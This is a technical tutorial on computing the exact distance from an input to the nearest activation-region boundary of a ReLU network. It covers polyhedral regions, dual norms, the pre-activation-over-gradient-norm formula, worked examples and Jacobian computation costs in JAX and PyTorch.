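# Computing the distance from an input to the nearest ReLU activation-region boundary

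## Gating patterns, activation regions and the ball to be found

A ReLU network is a neural network in which every hidden unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The ReLU is the only nonlinear step in the network, and it either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. Once we fix which of the two each ReLU does, the whole network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into flat-sided pieces and computes one affine function on each.

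Almost every input is the centre of a ball on which no ReLU changes state. Inside this ball the network is an affine function, so its gradient with respect to the input is constant. The boundary distance is the radius of the largest such ball.

The boundary distance is useful mainly because people rely on the gradient to measure how sensitive a prediction is to each input coordinate, and many methods for explaining predictions start from it. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) starts from the problem that the gradients of deep networks are unstable, which makes the explanations built on them unstable too. The boundary distance is a radius within which the gradient provably cannot change. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses the same structure in its OpenBox method,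 which turns a network into an equivalent set of linear classifiers and interprets each classifier by the features that dominate its prediction. Each interpretation is exact, but only within the region of input space where its classifier applies.

Finding the ball around one input requires only the piece that contains it. Mapping all the pieces is generally infeasible even for small networks, according to *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), which gives an upper bound of 2^n pieces for n neurons.

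### The gating pattern and an example network

The pre-activation z_j(x) is the input to neuron j's ReLU for network input x, and the activation a_j = ReLU(z_j) is the ReLU's output. A neuron is on if its pre-activation is above zero and off otherwise. The gating pattern, which most papers call the activation pattern, is the list of every neuron's state. An activation region is the set of inputs that share one gating pattern.

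The following example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, three ReLUs in its first hidden layer and two in its second:

- z1 = x1 + x2 − 1
- z2 = x1 − x2 + 0.5
- z3 = −x1 + 2x2 − 2
- z4 = 2a1 + a2 − a3 − 1.8
- z5 = 0.1a1 − 0.1a2 + 0.15

Its output is the class score a4 + a5 − 0.05. The sign of the score determines the class. At the input (1, 0.5) the first-layer pre-activations are 0.5, 1 and −2, so the activations are 0.5, 1 and 0. The second layer gives z4 = 1 + 1 − 0 − 1.8 = 0.2 and z5 = 0.05 − 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.1. The gating pattern is (on, on, off, on, on) and the score is 0.25.

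Conventions differ for a pre-activation of exactly zero. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, count the unit as off, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, count it as on, and Lee and colleagues allow both. The choice matters for counting regions but hardly matters for the distance, because it only assigns the dividing surface to one neighbouring region or the other, and an input on that surface has boundary distance zero either way.

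### Why the region is a convex polyhedron

A fixed gating pattern constrains x layer by layer. The first-layer pre-activations are unconditionally affine in x, because no ReLU has yet acted on the input. The prescribed state of each first-layer neuron therefore imposes one linear inequality on x, z_j(x) > 0 if the neuron should be on and z_j(x) ≤ 0 if it should be off.

Now suppose that the pre-activations of layer k are affine on the inputs that match the pattern in all earlier layers. Write them as the vector Vx + c. Matching the pattern in layer k as well adds one more linear inequality per neuron of that layer. On the inputs that satisfy these too, each ReLU of layer k simply multiplies its pre-activation by a constant, 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Let D be the diagonal matrix with those constants. The layer's output is D(Vx + c), and the next layer, with weights W and constants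 b, has pre-activations

WDVx + WDc + b,

which are again affine in x. The step repeats up to the last layer.

Each activation region of a network with N hidden neurons is therefore described by N linear inequalities. Each inequality defines a half-space, and their intersection is a convex polyhedron, which may be unbounded. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, apply the same induction to any piecewise linear activation function, so convexity is not specific to ReLU.

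Stargalla and colleagues show that any input satisfying all N inequalities has the prescribed gating pattern. This needs proof because the formula Vx + c for a deep neuron is correct only where the earlier layers match the pattern, yet the inequality applies it to the whole input space. The first-layer formulas are correct for every input, so an input that satisfies all the inequalities has the prescribed first-layer states. The second-layer formulas are then correct at this input, so its second-layer states are also as prescribed, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

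In the example network, a1 = z1, a2 = z2 and a3 = 0 throughout the region of (1, 0.5). Substituting gives

z4 = 2(x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2 + 0.5) − 1.8 = 3x1 + x2 − 3.3

z5 = 0.1(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.1(x1 − x2 + 0.5) + 0.15 = 0.2x2

and a score of 3x1 + 1.2x2 − 3.35. The five inequalities follow.

| Neuron | Value at (1, 0.5) | State | Affine form in the region | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | on | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 > 1 |
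| 2 | 1 | on | x1 − x2 + 0.5 | x1 − x2 > −0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | off | −x1 + 2x2 − 2 | −x1 + 2x2 ≤ 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | on | 3x1 + x2 − 3.3 | 3x1 + x2 > 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | on | 0.2x2 | x2 > 0 |

The region has corners at (1.1, 0), (0.7, 1.2) and (1, 1.5) and is unbounded on the right. Five inequalities define it, but it has only four sides. Adding a third of neuron 4's inequality to two thirds of neuron 5's gives x1 + x2 > 1.1, which implies neuron 1's inequality, x1 + x2 > 1. Neuron 1's inequality is therefore a redundant constraint, meaning that dropping it doesn't change the region. Each of the other four inequalities contributes a facet, a flat side of dimension one less than the input space.

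Many of a region's inequalities are often redundant. Stargalla and colleagues give an example of a six-neuron network with a region that needs only two of its six inequalities; one of the redundant ones is 0 ≤ 0. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all weights, the average number of facets per region is at most twice the input dimension, regardless of the network's width or depth. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with 3,072 hidden neurons on images of 784 pixels. Regions of a network that size have at most 1,568 facets on average, so on average about half or more of the inequalities are redundant. However, this average is over all regions, and Gaines and Bi found that regions containing data points tend to have more neighbours than the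 others.

A neuron hyperplane is the set where a neuron's affine form equals zero, which is a straight line when there are two inputs. A first-layer neuron switches on its hyperplane everywhere in input space. A deeper neuron's hyperplane matches its switching set only within the current region and on its boundary. For example, neuron 4 switches along 3x1 + x2 = 3.3 up to the corner (0.7, 1.2), where neuron 2 turns off, and then along x1 + x2 = 1.9. Hanin and Rolnick call the true switching sets "bent hyperplanes" and show that, for almost all weights, they bend only where they meet the switching set of a neuron in an earlier layer. This bending doesn't affect the ball, which stops at the first facet it touches.

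### Balls, norms and dual norms

"Largest ball" has no meaning until one says how to measure a step δ from the input. Three norms dominate the literature:

- The l_1 norm adds up the absolute changes of all coordinates. Its ball in the plane is a square standing on a corner.
- The l_2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and its ball is round.
- The l_∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. Its ball is an upright square, and for images it allows every pixel to move by up to the radius at once.

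At equal radius, the l_1 ball fits inside the l_2 ball, which fits inside the l_∞ ball. The boundary distance of a given input is therefore smallest in l_∞ and largest in l_1, so distances reported in different norms cannot be compared directly. Distances also depend on the scale of the inputs. Zhang and Wu trained on pixels rescaled to [−1, 1], which doubles every distance relative to pixels in [0, 1].

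A ball with finitely many corners lies inside a convex region exactly when all its corners do. An l_1 ball in d dimensions has 2d corners, one in each direction along each axis, so Lee and colleagues can check them all. An l_∞ ball has 2^d corners, too many to check for an input the size of an image.

The dual norm handles all the l_p norms together. If l_p measures steps in input space, then l_q measures gradients, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Thus l_1 and l_∞ are dual to each other, and l_2 is dual to itself. The dual norm of a gradient g is the largest value of g·δ over steps δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ 1. Hölder's inequality, |g·δ| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, gives the upper limit, and some step always attains it.

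Neuron 4 of the example has gradient (3, 1) in the region. Within an l_∞ ball of radius ε, z4 falls most when both coordinates drop by ε, which lowers it by 4ε. In an l_2 ball, the largest drop comes from moving directly against the gradient and is √10 ε, about 3.16ε. In an l_1 ball, it comes from lowering x1 alone by ε and is 3ε. The factors 4, √10 and 3 are the l_1, l_2 and l_∞ norms of (3, 1), which are dual to the norms that define the three balls. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this fact to derive the boundary distance as the smallest ratio of a pre-activation's absolute value to the dual norm of its gradient.

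### Distances that are easy to confuse

Several radii in the literature resemble the boundary distance and often have similar names. At (1, 0.5), the boundary distance is 0.2/√10, or about 0.063, and neuron 4 is the one that switches. This distance and those below are in l_2.

**The distance to a change of the affine function** can be larger than the distance to the nearest region boundary, because two neighbouring regions have different gating patterns but may compute the same function. At the input (0.4, 1.1) in the example network, neuron 3 switches on about 0.089 away, but the output doesn't change because neuron 3 feeds only neuron 4, which is off on both sides. The score stays 0.1x1 + 0.1x2 until neuron 2 switches on, about 0.141 away. Hanin and Rolnick name two ways this can happen, a whole layer that is off and weights in a special position. They also prove that if every layer has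 at least one neuron on in both regions, the two gradients differ for all but a measure-zero set of parameters. The example falls in that set because the weight from neuron 3 to neuron 5 is exactly zero. One can probably ignore this for dense trained weights, but pruning produces exact zeros by design.

The boundary distance is thus a lower bound on how far the affine formula remains valid, as Lee and colleagues and Singla and Feizi both point out. Networks that compute the same function can have different boundary distances. For example, adding two identical neurons to the first layer, with output weights that cancel, leaves every output unchanged but can make the boundary distance arbitrarily small. Some papers use "linear region" to mean the activation region, while others use it for the larger set with one affine function. Stargalla and colleagues distinguish six non-equivalent definitions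 in use. One of their small networks has seven activation regions, but only four or three regions under the definitions based on the function alone, depending on whether each region must be convex.

**The distance to the decision boundary** is instead how far the input can move before the top class changes. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) calls this pointwise robustness and presents GeoCert, an algorithm that computes it by extending the ball across one region after another. At (1, 0.5) it is 0.25, four times the distance to the nearest activation-region boundary. Beyond the line where neuron 4 turns off, the score is 0.2x2 − 0.05, which reaches zero at x2 = 0.25, and no other ReLU switches within that radius. Measuring the distance to the zero line of the local score, 3x1 + 1.2x2 − 3.35, gives the wrong answer, 0.077, because the nearest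 point on that line lies outside the region and the true score there is still positive.

The decision boundary can also be nearer than the region boundary. At (1.1, 0.1), in the same region, the class changes at a distance of 0.022 and the first ReLU switches at 0.032, so the local affine score gives the exact distance to the class change. Croce and colleagues prove that if the local affine classifier's decision boundary is at least as near as the region boundary, its distance is the true pointwise robustness. Otherwise, the distance to the region boundary is a lower bound on the robustness. A large distance to the region boundary therefore does not by itself make a prediction robust. Lee and colleagues note that a gradient can be perfectly stable and also large, and a large gradient makes it easier to find a small change that flips the class.

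Pointwise robustness is also much harder to compute than the distance to the activation-region boundary, and is NP-complete in the l_∞ norm. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the decision boundary is flat within one activation region, so finding its nearest point there is trivial, but the number of relevant regions and the way their pieces join can be very complicated. The distance to the activation-region boundary avoids this difficulty because it involves only one region.

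**The largest ball anywhere in the region** has a free centre, meaning that the centre is not fixed at a given input. This centre is the Chebyshev centre of the polyhedron, and one linear program finds it. Jordan and colleagues call the ball with a fixed centre the "centered Chebyshev ball", so the two are easy to confuse. Zhang and Wu computed the free-centre radius for the regions of trained networks to indicate how narrow those regions are. That is a sensible use, but the radius does not show how close any particular input lies to the region's boundary.

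The free-centre ball may not exist. The example region widens without limit to the right, so it contains balls of every size, while the ball around (1, 0.5) still has radius 0.063. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) deals with this problem by restricting every coordinate to the range from −100 to 100, and Zhang and Wu use the natural limits of pixel values. The result then depends on the chosen limits. If x1 and x2 must lie between 0 and 2, the largest ball in the example region has radius 0.604 and is centred at about (1.40, 1.02).

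The distance to a switch also depends on the space in which it is measured. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures how far the representation at each layer lies from that layer's own switching hyperplanes. For neuron 4, this treats a1, a2 and a3 as free coordinates, with gradient (2, 1, −1), and gives a distance of 0.2/√6, about 0.082. The input-space distance to the same switch is 0.063. The two differ because the earlier layers stretch or shrink a change in the input before it reaches the neuron, so a layer-wise distance cannot be used as the radius of a ball around the input.

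## The exact formula, pre-activation divided by gradient norm

Let g_j be the gradient of neuron j's pre-activation with respect to the network's input. Throughout the activation region of x this gradient is constant, and a step δ that stays in the region changes the pre-activation to z_j(x) + g_j·δ. The boundary distance in the l_p norm is

d_p(x) = min over all neurons j of |z_j(x)| / ‖g_j‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

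The numerator is how much the pre-activation has to change to reach zero, and the denominator is the fastest it can change per unit of distance in input space. One forward pass gives every numerator. Computing the gradients takes more work, but no optimisation solver is needed.

Two groups published the formula in 2019. Croce and colleagues prove it for every l_p norm, as a step towards training classifiers with provable robustness. Lee and colleagues, who wanted stable gradients, prove the l_2 case and credit the general version to Croce and colleagues in a footnote. Jordan and colleagues also derive it in the appendix to their GeoCert paper.

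The proof first uses Hölder's inequality to get the distance from x to a single neuron's hyperplane. It must then show that the nearest of these hyperplanes bounds the region, because a hyperplane extends beyond the region and its closest point to x could lie outside it.

### The distance to one hyperplane

Take a neuron with pre-activation z at x and a nonzero gradient g. A step δ lands on its hyperplane exactly when g·δ = −z. Hölder's inequality then gives

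|z| = |g·δ| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p,

so every such step has length at least |z| / ‖g‖_q. Some step has exactly this length, and for the common norms it is easy to write down:

- In l_2, move straight along the gradient line, δ = −z g / ‖g‖_2².
- In l_∞, move every coordinate by the same amount, |z| / ‖g‖_1, each in the direction that brings the pre-activation closer to zero.
- In l_1, change only the coordinate with the largest gradient entry g_i, by −z / g_i.

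Neuron 4 of the example network has z4 = 0.2 and gradient (3, 1) at the input (1, 0.5). The shortest l_2 step is (−0.06, −0.02), which reaches the hyperplane 3x1 + x2 = 3.3 at (0.94, 0.48) after a distance of 0.2/√10, or 0.0632. The shortest l_∞ step reaches it at (0.95, 0.45), a distance of 0.05, and the shortest l_1 step reaches it at (0.933, 0.5), a distance of 0.0667.

One line of the printed proof by Croce and colleagues has ‖w‖_p in the denominator where ‖w‖_q is meant, though the lemma itself is correct. The same slip in code makes l_∞ distances too large, because it divides by the largest absolute gradient entry instead of the sum of the absolute entries. For neuron 4 it gives 0.0667 instead of 0.05, and a ball of radius 0.0667 has a corner at (0.933, 0.433), where neuron 4 is already off. With d inputs the overstatement can reach a factor of d, so for images it could be in the hundreds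 or more. In l_1 the slip makes the distance too short, which is at least safe, and in l_2 it has no effect because l_2 is its own dual.

### Why the nearest hyperplane bounds the region

Let r be the smallest ratio and let k be a neuron that attains it.

*The ball of radius r fits inside the region.* Any step δ shorter than r changes neuron j's affine form by at most ‖g_j‖_q ‖δ‖_p. If g_j is nonzero, this is less than |z_j(x)|, because r is no larger than neuron j's ratio. If g_j is zero, the form doesn't change. No form changes sign, so x + δ satisfies all N inequalities of the region. By the layer-by-layer argument in the previous section, x + δ then has the same gating pattern as x, including for the deep neurons.

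*No larger ball fits.* The shortest step from x to neuron k's hyperplane has length r. Along this step, every other neuron's form changes by at most ‖g_j‖_q r, which is at most |z_j(x)|, so none reaches zero before the step ends. The endpoint therefore lies on the region's boundary. Going any further in the same direction changes the sign of neuron k's form, which violates one of the region's inequalities, so the gating pattern differs from that of x.

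Hence r is exactly the boundary distance.

The argument also works for deep networks. A deep neuron's affine form matches its pre-activation only within the current region and on its boundary, but the argument uses these forms only to check whether a point satisfies the region's inequalities. It does not depend on the neuron's true pre-activation beyond the boundary.

Jordan and colleagues reach the same result by writing the problem as an optimisation with one unknown, the radius t. If the region's inequalities are a_i·x ≤ b_i, the task is to make t as large as possible while every point x + tv with ‖v‖_p ≤ 1 satisfies them. The worst direction v for inequality i makes a_i·v equal to the dual norm of a_i, so the inequality becomes

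t ≤ (b_i − a_i·x) / ‖a_i‖_q.

Each inequality gives an upper bound on t, and the distance is the smallest of these bounds. Finding the largest ball with a free centre needs a linear program because the bounds depend on x, so one has to choose x and t together.

Lee and colleagues computed l_1 distances by searching from the input along each of the 2d axis directions. They used repeated halving to locate the edge of the region to within 10^−7 in each direction, then took the smallest distance. The general formula gives the same number without a search. For each j, it divides |z_j| by the largest absolute entry of g_j, and the smallest of these ratios is the distance. The search is still a useful independent check, since it only needs to test whether a point has the input's gating pattern.

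### The ratios in the example network

The table gives the ratio of each neuron at (1, 0.5) in three norms.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Gradient | Ratio in l_∞ | Ratio in l_2 | Ratio in l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.354 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.707 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | (−1, 2) | 0.667 | 0.894 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | (3, 1) | **0.05** | **0.0632** | **0.0667** |
| 5 | 0.1 | (0, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

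Neuron 4 has the smallest ratio in every column, so it sets the boundary distance in all three norms. At the l_2 touching point, (0.94, 0.48), the other four pre-activations are 0.42, 0.96, −1.98 and 0.096, and none has changed sign, as the proof requires.

Neuron 5 has the smallest pre-activation, but its hyperplane is almost eight times as far away as neuron 4's in l_2. A pre-activation's size doesn't determine the distance by itself, because it depends on how the neuron's weights are scaled. If we multiply neuron 5's incoming weights and its constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function and has the same activation regions, but neuron 5's pre-activation at (1, 0.5) rises from 0.1 to 1. Its gradient norm grows by the same factor, so the ratio is still 0.5.

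The gradient must also be taken with respect to the network's input. Dividing by the norm of the neuron's own weight vector, as *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* does for its layer-wise distances, gives the right result only for first-layer neurons. For neuron 5, it gives 0.707.

Which neuron is nearest can depend on the norm. At (1.35, 0.3), in the same region, neuron 4 has pre-activation 1.05 and neuron 5 has 0.06. In l_∞ the ratios are 0.2625 and 0.3, so neuron 4 is nearest. In l_2 they are 0.332 and 0.3, so neuron 5 is nearest. A gradient with one nonzero coordinate, such as (0, 0.2), has the same length in every dual norm. A gradient spread over many coordinates is much longer in l_1 than in l_2, so its hyperplane is relatively closer when distance is measured in l_∞.

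The distances in different norms still constrain one another. For any vector in d dimensions, the l_2 norm is at least the l_∞ norm and at most √d times as large, and the l_1 norm is at least the l_2 norm and at most √d times as large. Applying these bounds to every gradient in the formula gives

d_2 ≤ d_1 ≤ √d · d_2 and d_∞ ≤ d_2 ≤ √d · d_∞.

These inequalities can be used to check reported numbers. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary four-layer network on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and measured both distances on the test images. The median was 0.0053 in l_1 and 0.0006 in l_2. The ratio is about nine, which is between 1 and √784 = 28, as expected. The two distances also ranked the images in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98, so the choice between l_1 and l_2 probably matters little when comparing inputs to the same network.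 For a typical digit, a change far too small to see is enough to leave the region on which this network's gradient is guaranteed constant.

### What the other ratios mean

The smallest ratio is the exact distance to the region's edge. Jordan and colleagues point out that every other ratio is a lower bound on the distance to that neuron's facet, because the facet is only part of the neuron's hyperplane and the hyperplane's nearest point may lie outside it. For example, neuron 5's hyperplane is the line x2 = 0, and its nearest point to (1, 0.5) is (1, 0), which violates neuron 4's inequality. The facet begins at the corner (1.1, 0), so its distance is 0.510 rather than 0.5. Neuron 1 has a ratio of 0.354 but no facet, since its inequality is redundant.

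Computing the true facet distances requires a linear or quadratic program for each facet. Their minimum equals the smallest of the lower bounds, because that bound is attained at a point on the region's boundary. For the same reason, redundant constraints don't need to be removed first. A redundant constraint can't have a ratio below the true distance, because its hyperplane would then pass through the region's interior, and the constraint would not be redundant.

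For a first-layer neuron j, the ratio is a radius within which the neuron cannot switch, because its hyperplane is its switching set everywhere. For a deeper neuron, the ratio can overstate that radius. At the input (0.5, 1.05) in the example network, neuron 1 is on and neurons 2 and 3 are off, so z4 = 2x1 + 2x2 − 3.8 = −0.7. The gradient is (2, 2) and the l_2 ratio is 0.247. But neuron 2 is only 0.035 away from switching on, and beyond its line z4 follows the formula 3x1 + x2 − 3.3, which rises faster. Neuron 4 therefore switches on at (0.725, 1.125), only 0.237 from the input. The boundary distance at this input, 0.035, is still correct. Proving that a particular deep neuron is stable on a larger ball requires bounds that hold across several regions.

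The minimum has to include every neuron in the network. Leaving some out can only raise it, so a minimum over part of the network is an upper bound on the boundary distance and cannot be used to certify that the gradient stays constant. The first hidden layer takes the least computation because its gradients are its weights. At (1, 0.5), the minimum over that layer alone is 0.354, more than five times the true distance.

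### Zero gradients and inputs on a boundary

**A neuron with zero gradient** has a constant pre-activation on the whole region, so it can't switch there and its ratio counts as infinite. This happens, for example, when every neuron that feeds it is off. At the input (0, 0.8), all three first-layer neurons of the example network are off. Neurons 4 and 5 then have constant pre-activations of −1.8 and 0.15, so neither limits the ball. The first-layer ratios are 0.141, 0.212 and 0.179, so the boundary distance is 0.141. The distance is infinite only if every neuron has zero gradient, which requires all the first-layer weights to be zero.

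**When an input lies exactly on a boundary**, some neuron has zero pre-activation and a nonzero gradient, so the ratio and the distance are both zero. Lee and colleagues allow the ReLU's derivative at zero to be either 0 or 1, provided the gradients of all neurons follow the same choice. Exact zeros are rare for ordinary data, but if the first layer has no bias terms, an all-black image (all pixels zero) puts every first-layer neuron exactly on its boundary.

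**A zero pre-activation with a zero gradient** looks similar but has the opposite meaning. This happens at the last neuron of the six-neuron network by Stargalla and colleagues from the previous section, which has no constants. In the region where the inputs satisfy x > 0 and y > x, that neuron receives only the output of a neuron that is off, which gives the inequality 0 ≤ 0. At the input (1, 2), its ratio is 0/0, and the smallest of the other five ratios is 1/√2, or about 0.707. This is the boundary distance, since the nearest edge of the region is the line y = x.

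Floating-point division turns 0/0 into "not a number", which can corrupt the minimum distance. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator, a common remedy, makes the result 0, which wrongly places an interior input on a boundary. The program should test for a zero gradient first and skip the neuron. Jordan and colleagues allow for such neurons in their notation by giving each neuron one of three states, the third for a pre-activation that is identically zero.

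### When the nearest switch leaves the output unchanged

The boundary distance is only a lower bound on how far the affine formula remains valid. A simple calculation shows whether the bound is tight.

Suppose that only neuron k switches at the touching point. This is the normal case, since Jordan and colleagues prove that for parameters in general position, two regions that share a facet differ in the state of exactly one ReLU. Let s be the derivative of the network's output with respect to neuron k's activation a_k, with the later neurons held in their current states. Neuron k contributes s·z_k to the output when it is on and nothing when it is off, so crossing the facet changes the output's gradient by s·g_k or −s·g_k, depending on the direction. Since g_k is not zero, the affine function stays the same exactly when s = 0. If the network has several outputs, s must be zero for each.

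For neuron 4 at (1, 0.5), s = 1. Switching it off subtracts its gradient (3, 1) from the score's gradient (3, 1.2), leaving (0, 0.2), so the affine formula does change at a distance of 0.0632 from the input. Neuron 3 has s = 0 at (0.4, 1.1), the earlier example where a switch leaves the score unchanged. The derivative must be taken with respect to the ReLU's output a_k. The derivative with respect to its input z_k is zero for every neuron that is off, so using it would lead to the wrong conclusion that switching any of them on has no effect.

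Several neurons can also share one hyperplane and cancel one another. The simplest case is the pair ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), where t is an affine function of the input. It equals t everywhere, although both neurons switch at t = 0 and neither has a zero output weight. Stargalla and colleagues give the exact condition for networks with one hidden layer. Group the neurons by hyperplane, pick one neuron r in each group, and write the pre-activation of every neuron i in the group as c_i z_r. If w_i is neuron i's output weight, the group leaves the function affine across its hyperplane exactly when

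the sum of w_i c_i over neurons with c_i > 0 equals the sum of w_i c_i over neurons with c_i < 0.

For the pair above, the weights are 1 and −1 and the factors are 1 and −1, so both sums are 1. A neuron that shares its hyperplane with no other neuron satisfies the condition only if its output weight is zero.

With one hidden layer, this condition gives the exact range of the affine formula, which is the smallest ratio among the neurons left after discarding every group that satisfies the condition. The range is exact because, as Stargalla and colleagues show, the network computes different affine functions on the two sides of each remaining hyperplane. In a deeper network, a neuron can be irrelevant to the output in one region and affect it in the next, so s = 0 means only that the formula still holds just across the nearest facet. Finding where it stops holding requires extending the ball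 into the neighbouring region and computing new gradients there.

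## Computing the gradients of all neurons, and what it costs

The exact formula needs one input gradient for each of the network's N neurons. These gradients are the rows of the Jacobian of the pre-activations, an N × d matrix, where d is the number of inputs. Computing the Jacobian takes nearly all the time needed to compute the distance. A program can build it row by row, column by column or layer by layer. All three methods give the same distance, but their running time and memory use differ a lot.

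### One backward pass per neuron

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a network is trained, gives one row at a time:

1. Run the network on x and store each neuron's state.
2. Take neuron j's incoming weights as a row vector, with one entry per neuron in the previous layer.
3. Set the entries of neurons that are off to zero and multiply the row by that layer's weight matrix.
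4. Repeat step 3 until the row has one entry per input.

Neuron 4 of the example network has incoming weights (2, 1, −1). At the input (1, 0.5), neuron 3 is off, so we replace its weight with 0 and get (2, 1, 0). Multiplying this row by the first-layer weights gives the gradient of neuron 4, which is 2(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (3, 1).

Each backward pass takes about as much work as a forward pass up to the neuron's layer. Computing the full Jacobian this way therefore takes up to N times the work of a forward pass. Memory use is low because the program can discard each gradient after computing its norm and updating the smallest ratio so far. This method is the natural one when only a few neurons matter.

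### The layer-by-layer recursion

Separate backward passes repeat work, since all neurons of a deep layer go back through the same earlier layers. The recursion does this work once by carrying the Jacobian forward. Let W_i be the weights of layer i, J_i the Jacobian of its pre-activations, and D_i its diagonal 0/1 gating matrix. Then

J_1 = W_1 and J_i = W_i D_(i−1) J_(i−1).

In the example network, J_1 has rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The gating matrix sets the last row to zero. Multiplying the result by the second-layer weights gives the gradients of neurons 4 and 5, which are (3, 1) and (0, 0.2).

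If layer i has n_i neurons, its step takes n_i × n_(i−1) × d multiplications. The program needs to keep only two neighbouring layers' Jacobians in memory at a time, because it can compute each layer's row norms as it goes.

For dense networks with many inputs, the recursion takes much more computation than a forward pass, because it propagates a matrix with d columns instead of a single vector. With 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 300 neurons, the recursion takes 212 million multiplications, while a forward pass up to the last hidden layer takes about 0.5 million. Croce and colleagues write the same matrices as explicit products and describe their computation as a small overhead on a forward pass, which is too optimistic for such networks.

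The recursion also needs each W_i as an explicit matrix. Lee and colleagues note that this makes it inefficient for convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights at every image position. The explicit matrix for such a layer is very large and mostly zeros.

### Freezing the gates

Lee and colleagues' own method avoids explicit matrices by using the network itself to compute the columns:

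1. Run the network on x and record which neurons are on.
2. Make a copy with the same weights and constants, but replace each ReLU with multiplication by its recorded 1 or 0.
3. Feed the copy a batch of d + 1 inputs: the zero vector and the d unit vectors, each of which has a 1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere.
4. Subtract every neuron's response to the zero vector from its response to unit vector k. The difference is the derivative of its pre-activation with respect to input k.

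The copy is affine everywhere, so the unit vectors give the correct derivatives even if they lie far outside the region of x. With the gates set by the input (1, 0.5), neuron 4's pre-activation in the copy is −3.3 for the zero vector, −0.3 for (1, 0) and −2.3 for (0, 1). Subtracting the first value from the other two gives the derivatives, 3 and 1. The original network would give −1.3 for the zero vector and −1.8 for (0, 1), and so a derivative of −0.5 instead of 1, because neurons change state between those inputs.

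In 2019 Lee and colleagues timed training steps on MNIST with this 784-input, four-layer network and 64 images per step. An ordinary step took 0.00129 seconds. Adding a training penalty on the gradient norms of all 1,200 neurons raised this to 0.312 seconds with backpropagation and 0.0267 seconds with frozen gates. The frozen-gate step was about 12 times as fast as the backpropagation step but still took about 21 times as long as an ordinary one.

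Their operation count predicts a much larger advantage than the measured one. It counts any batched matrix multiplication as one unit, regardless of size, which gives 8 units for frozen gates and 6,000 for backpropagation. Counting individual multiplications predicts almost no advantage, with 397 million per image for frozen gates and 444 million for backpropagation. The measured speed-up probably comes mostly from graphics processors computing a few large matrix products much faster than thousands of small ones.

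### Automatic differentiation in current libraries

Programmers rarely need to write the frozen copy by hand, because automatic differentiation libraries can compute the Jacobian in either of two modes. Forward mode multiplies the Jacobian by a direction v, so a unit vector gives one column. For a ReLU network, this is the same calculation as running the frozen copy with all constants set to zero, so the zero vector and the subtraction are unnecessary. Reverse mode, which is backpropagation, gives one row at a time.

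According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, computing either product takes about three times as much computation as evaluating the function. At a fixed input, each additional forward-mode direction adds about as much computation as one evaluation. Forward mode needs no more memory for a deeper network, but reverse mode has to store intermediate values from every layer.

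Both modes can now process many vectors at once. JAX batches backward passes with its vmap function, although Lee and colleagues wrote that backpropagation cannot run in parallel across neurons. In JAX's documentation example, 128 backward products took 70.5 milliseconds in a loop and 3.46 milliseconds as a batch. PyTorch has the same feature.

The usual advice is to compare the number of outputs with the number of inputs. PyTorch's *Jacobians, Hessians, hvp, vhp, and more* recommends the forward-mode function jacfwd when there are more outputs, and the reverse-mode function jacrev otherwise. For a layer with 32 inputs and 2,048 outputs, jacfwd took 0.72 milliseconds and jacrev 8.44. With the sizes swapped, jacfwd took 6.97 and jacrev 0.47. (The tutorial's captions mix up the two cases, but its code and timings agree with the rule.)

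Either function here can compute the gradients by differentiating a function that returns the pre-activations of all layers as one vector. The vector must contain pre-activations, not activations, because an off neuron's activation has zero derivative, so the program would treat the neuron as unable to switch. At (0.4, 1.1) in the example network, using activations gives an l_2 distance of 0.354, although neuron 3 is 0.089 away from switching on.

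PyTorch's forward-mode function, jacfwd, stops with an error if the network contains an operation without forward-mode support. The alternative suggested on PyTorch's *torch.func.jacfwd* page is jacrev, which covers more operations. To save memory on large networks, jacrev can compute a limited number of rows at a time using the chunk_size setting described on PyTorch's *torch.func.jacrev* page. PyTorch's jacfwd has no such setting, so the user has to split the unit vectors into blocks. PyTorch and JAX both have a linearize function that evaluates the network at x once and returns a linear map to apply to each block. This avoids repeated work but stores intermediate values, so batched forward mode can be more efficient when all the directions are known in advance, according to JAX's documentation.

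### Which method to use

The table counts multiplications for one image in the network that Lee and colleagues timed.

| Method | Multiplications | What the program must hold in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass only | 0.5 million | One layer's activations |
| Layer-by-layer recursion | 212 million | Jacobians of two neighbouring layers |
| Frozen gates or forward mode | about 397 million | One layer's activations for each unit vector in the batch |
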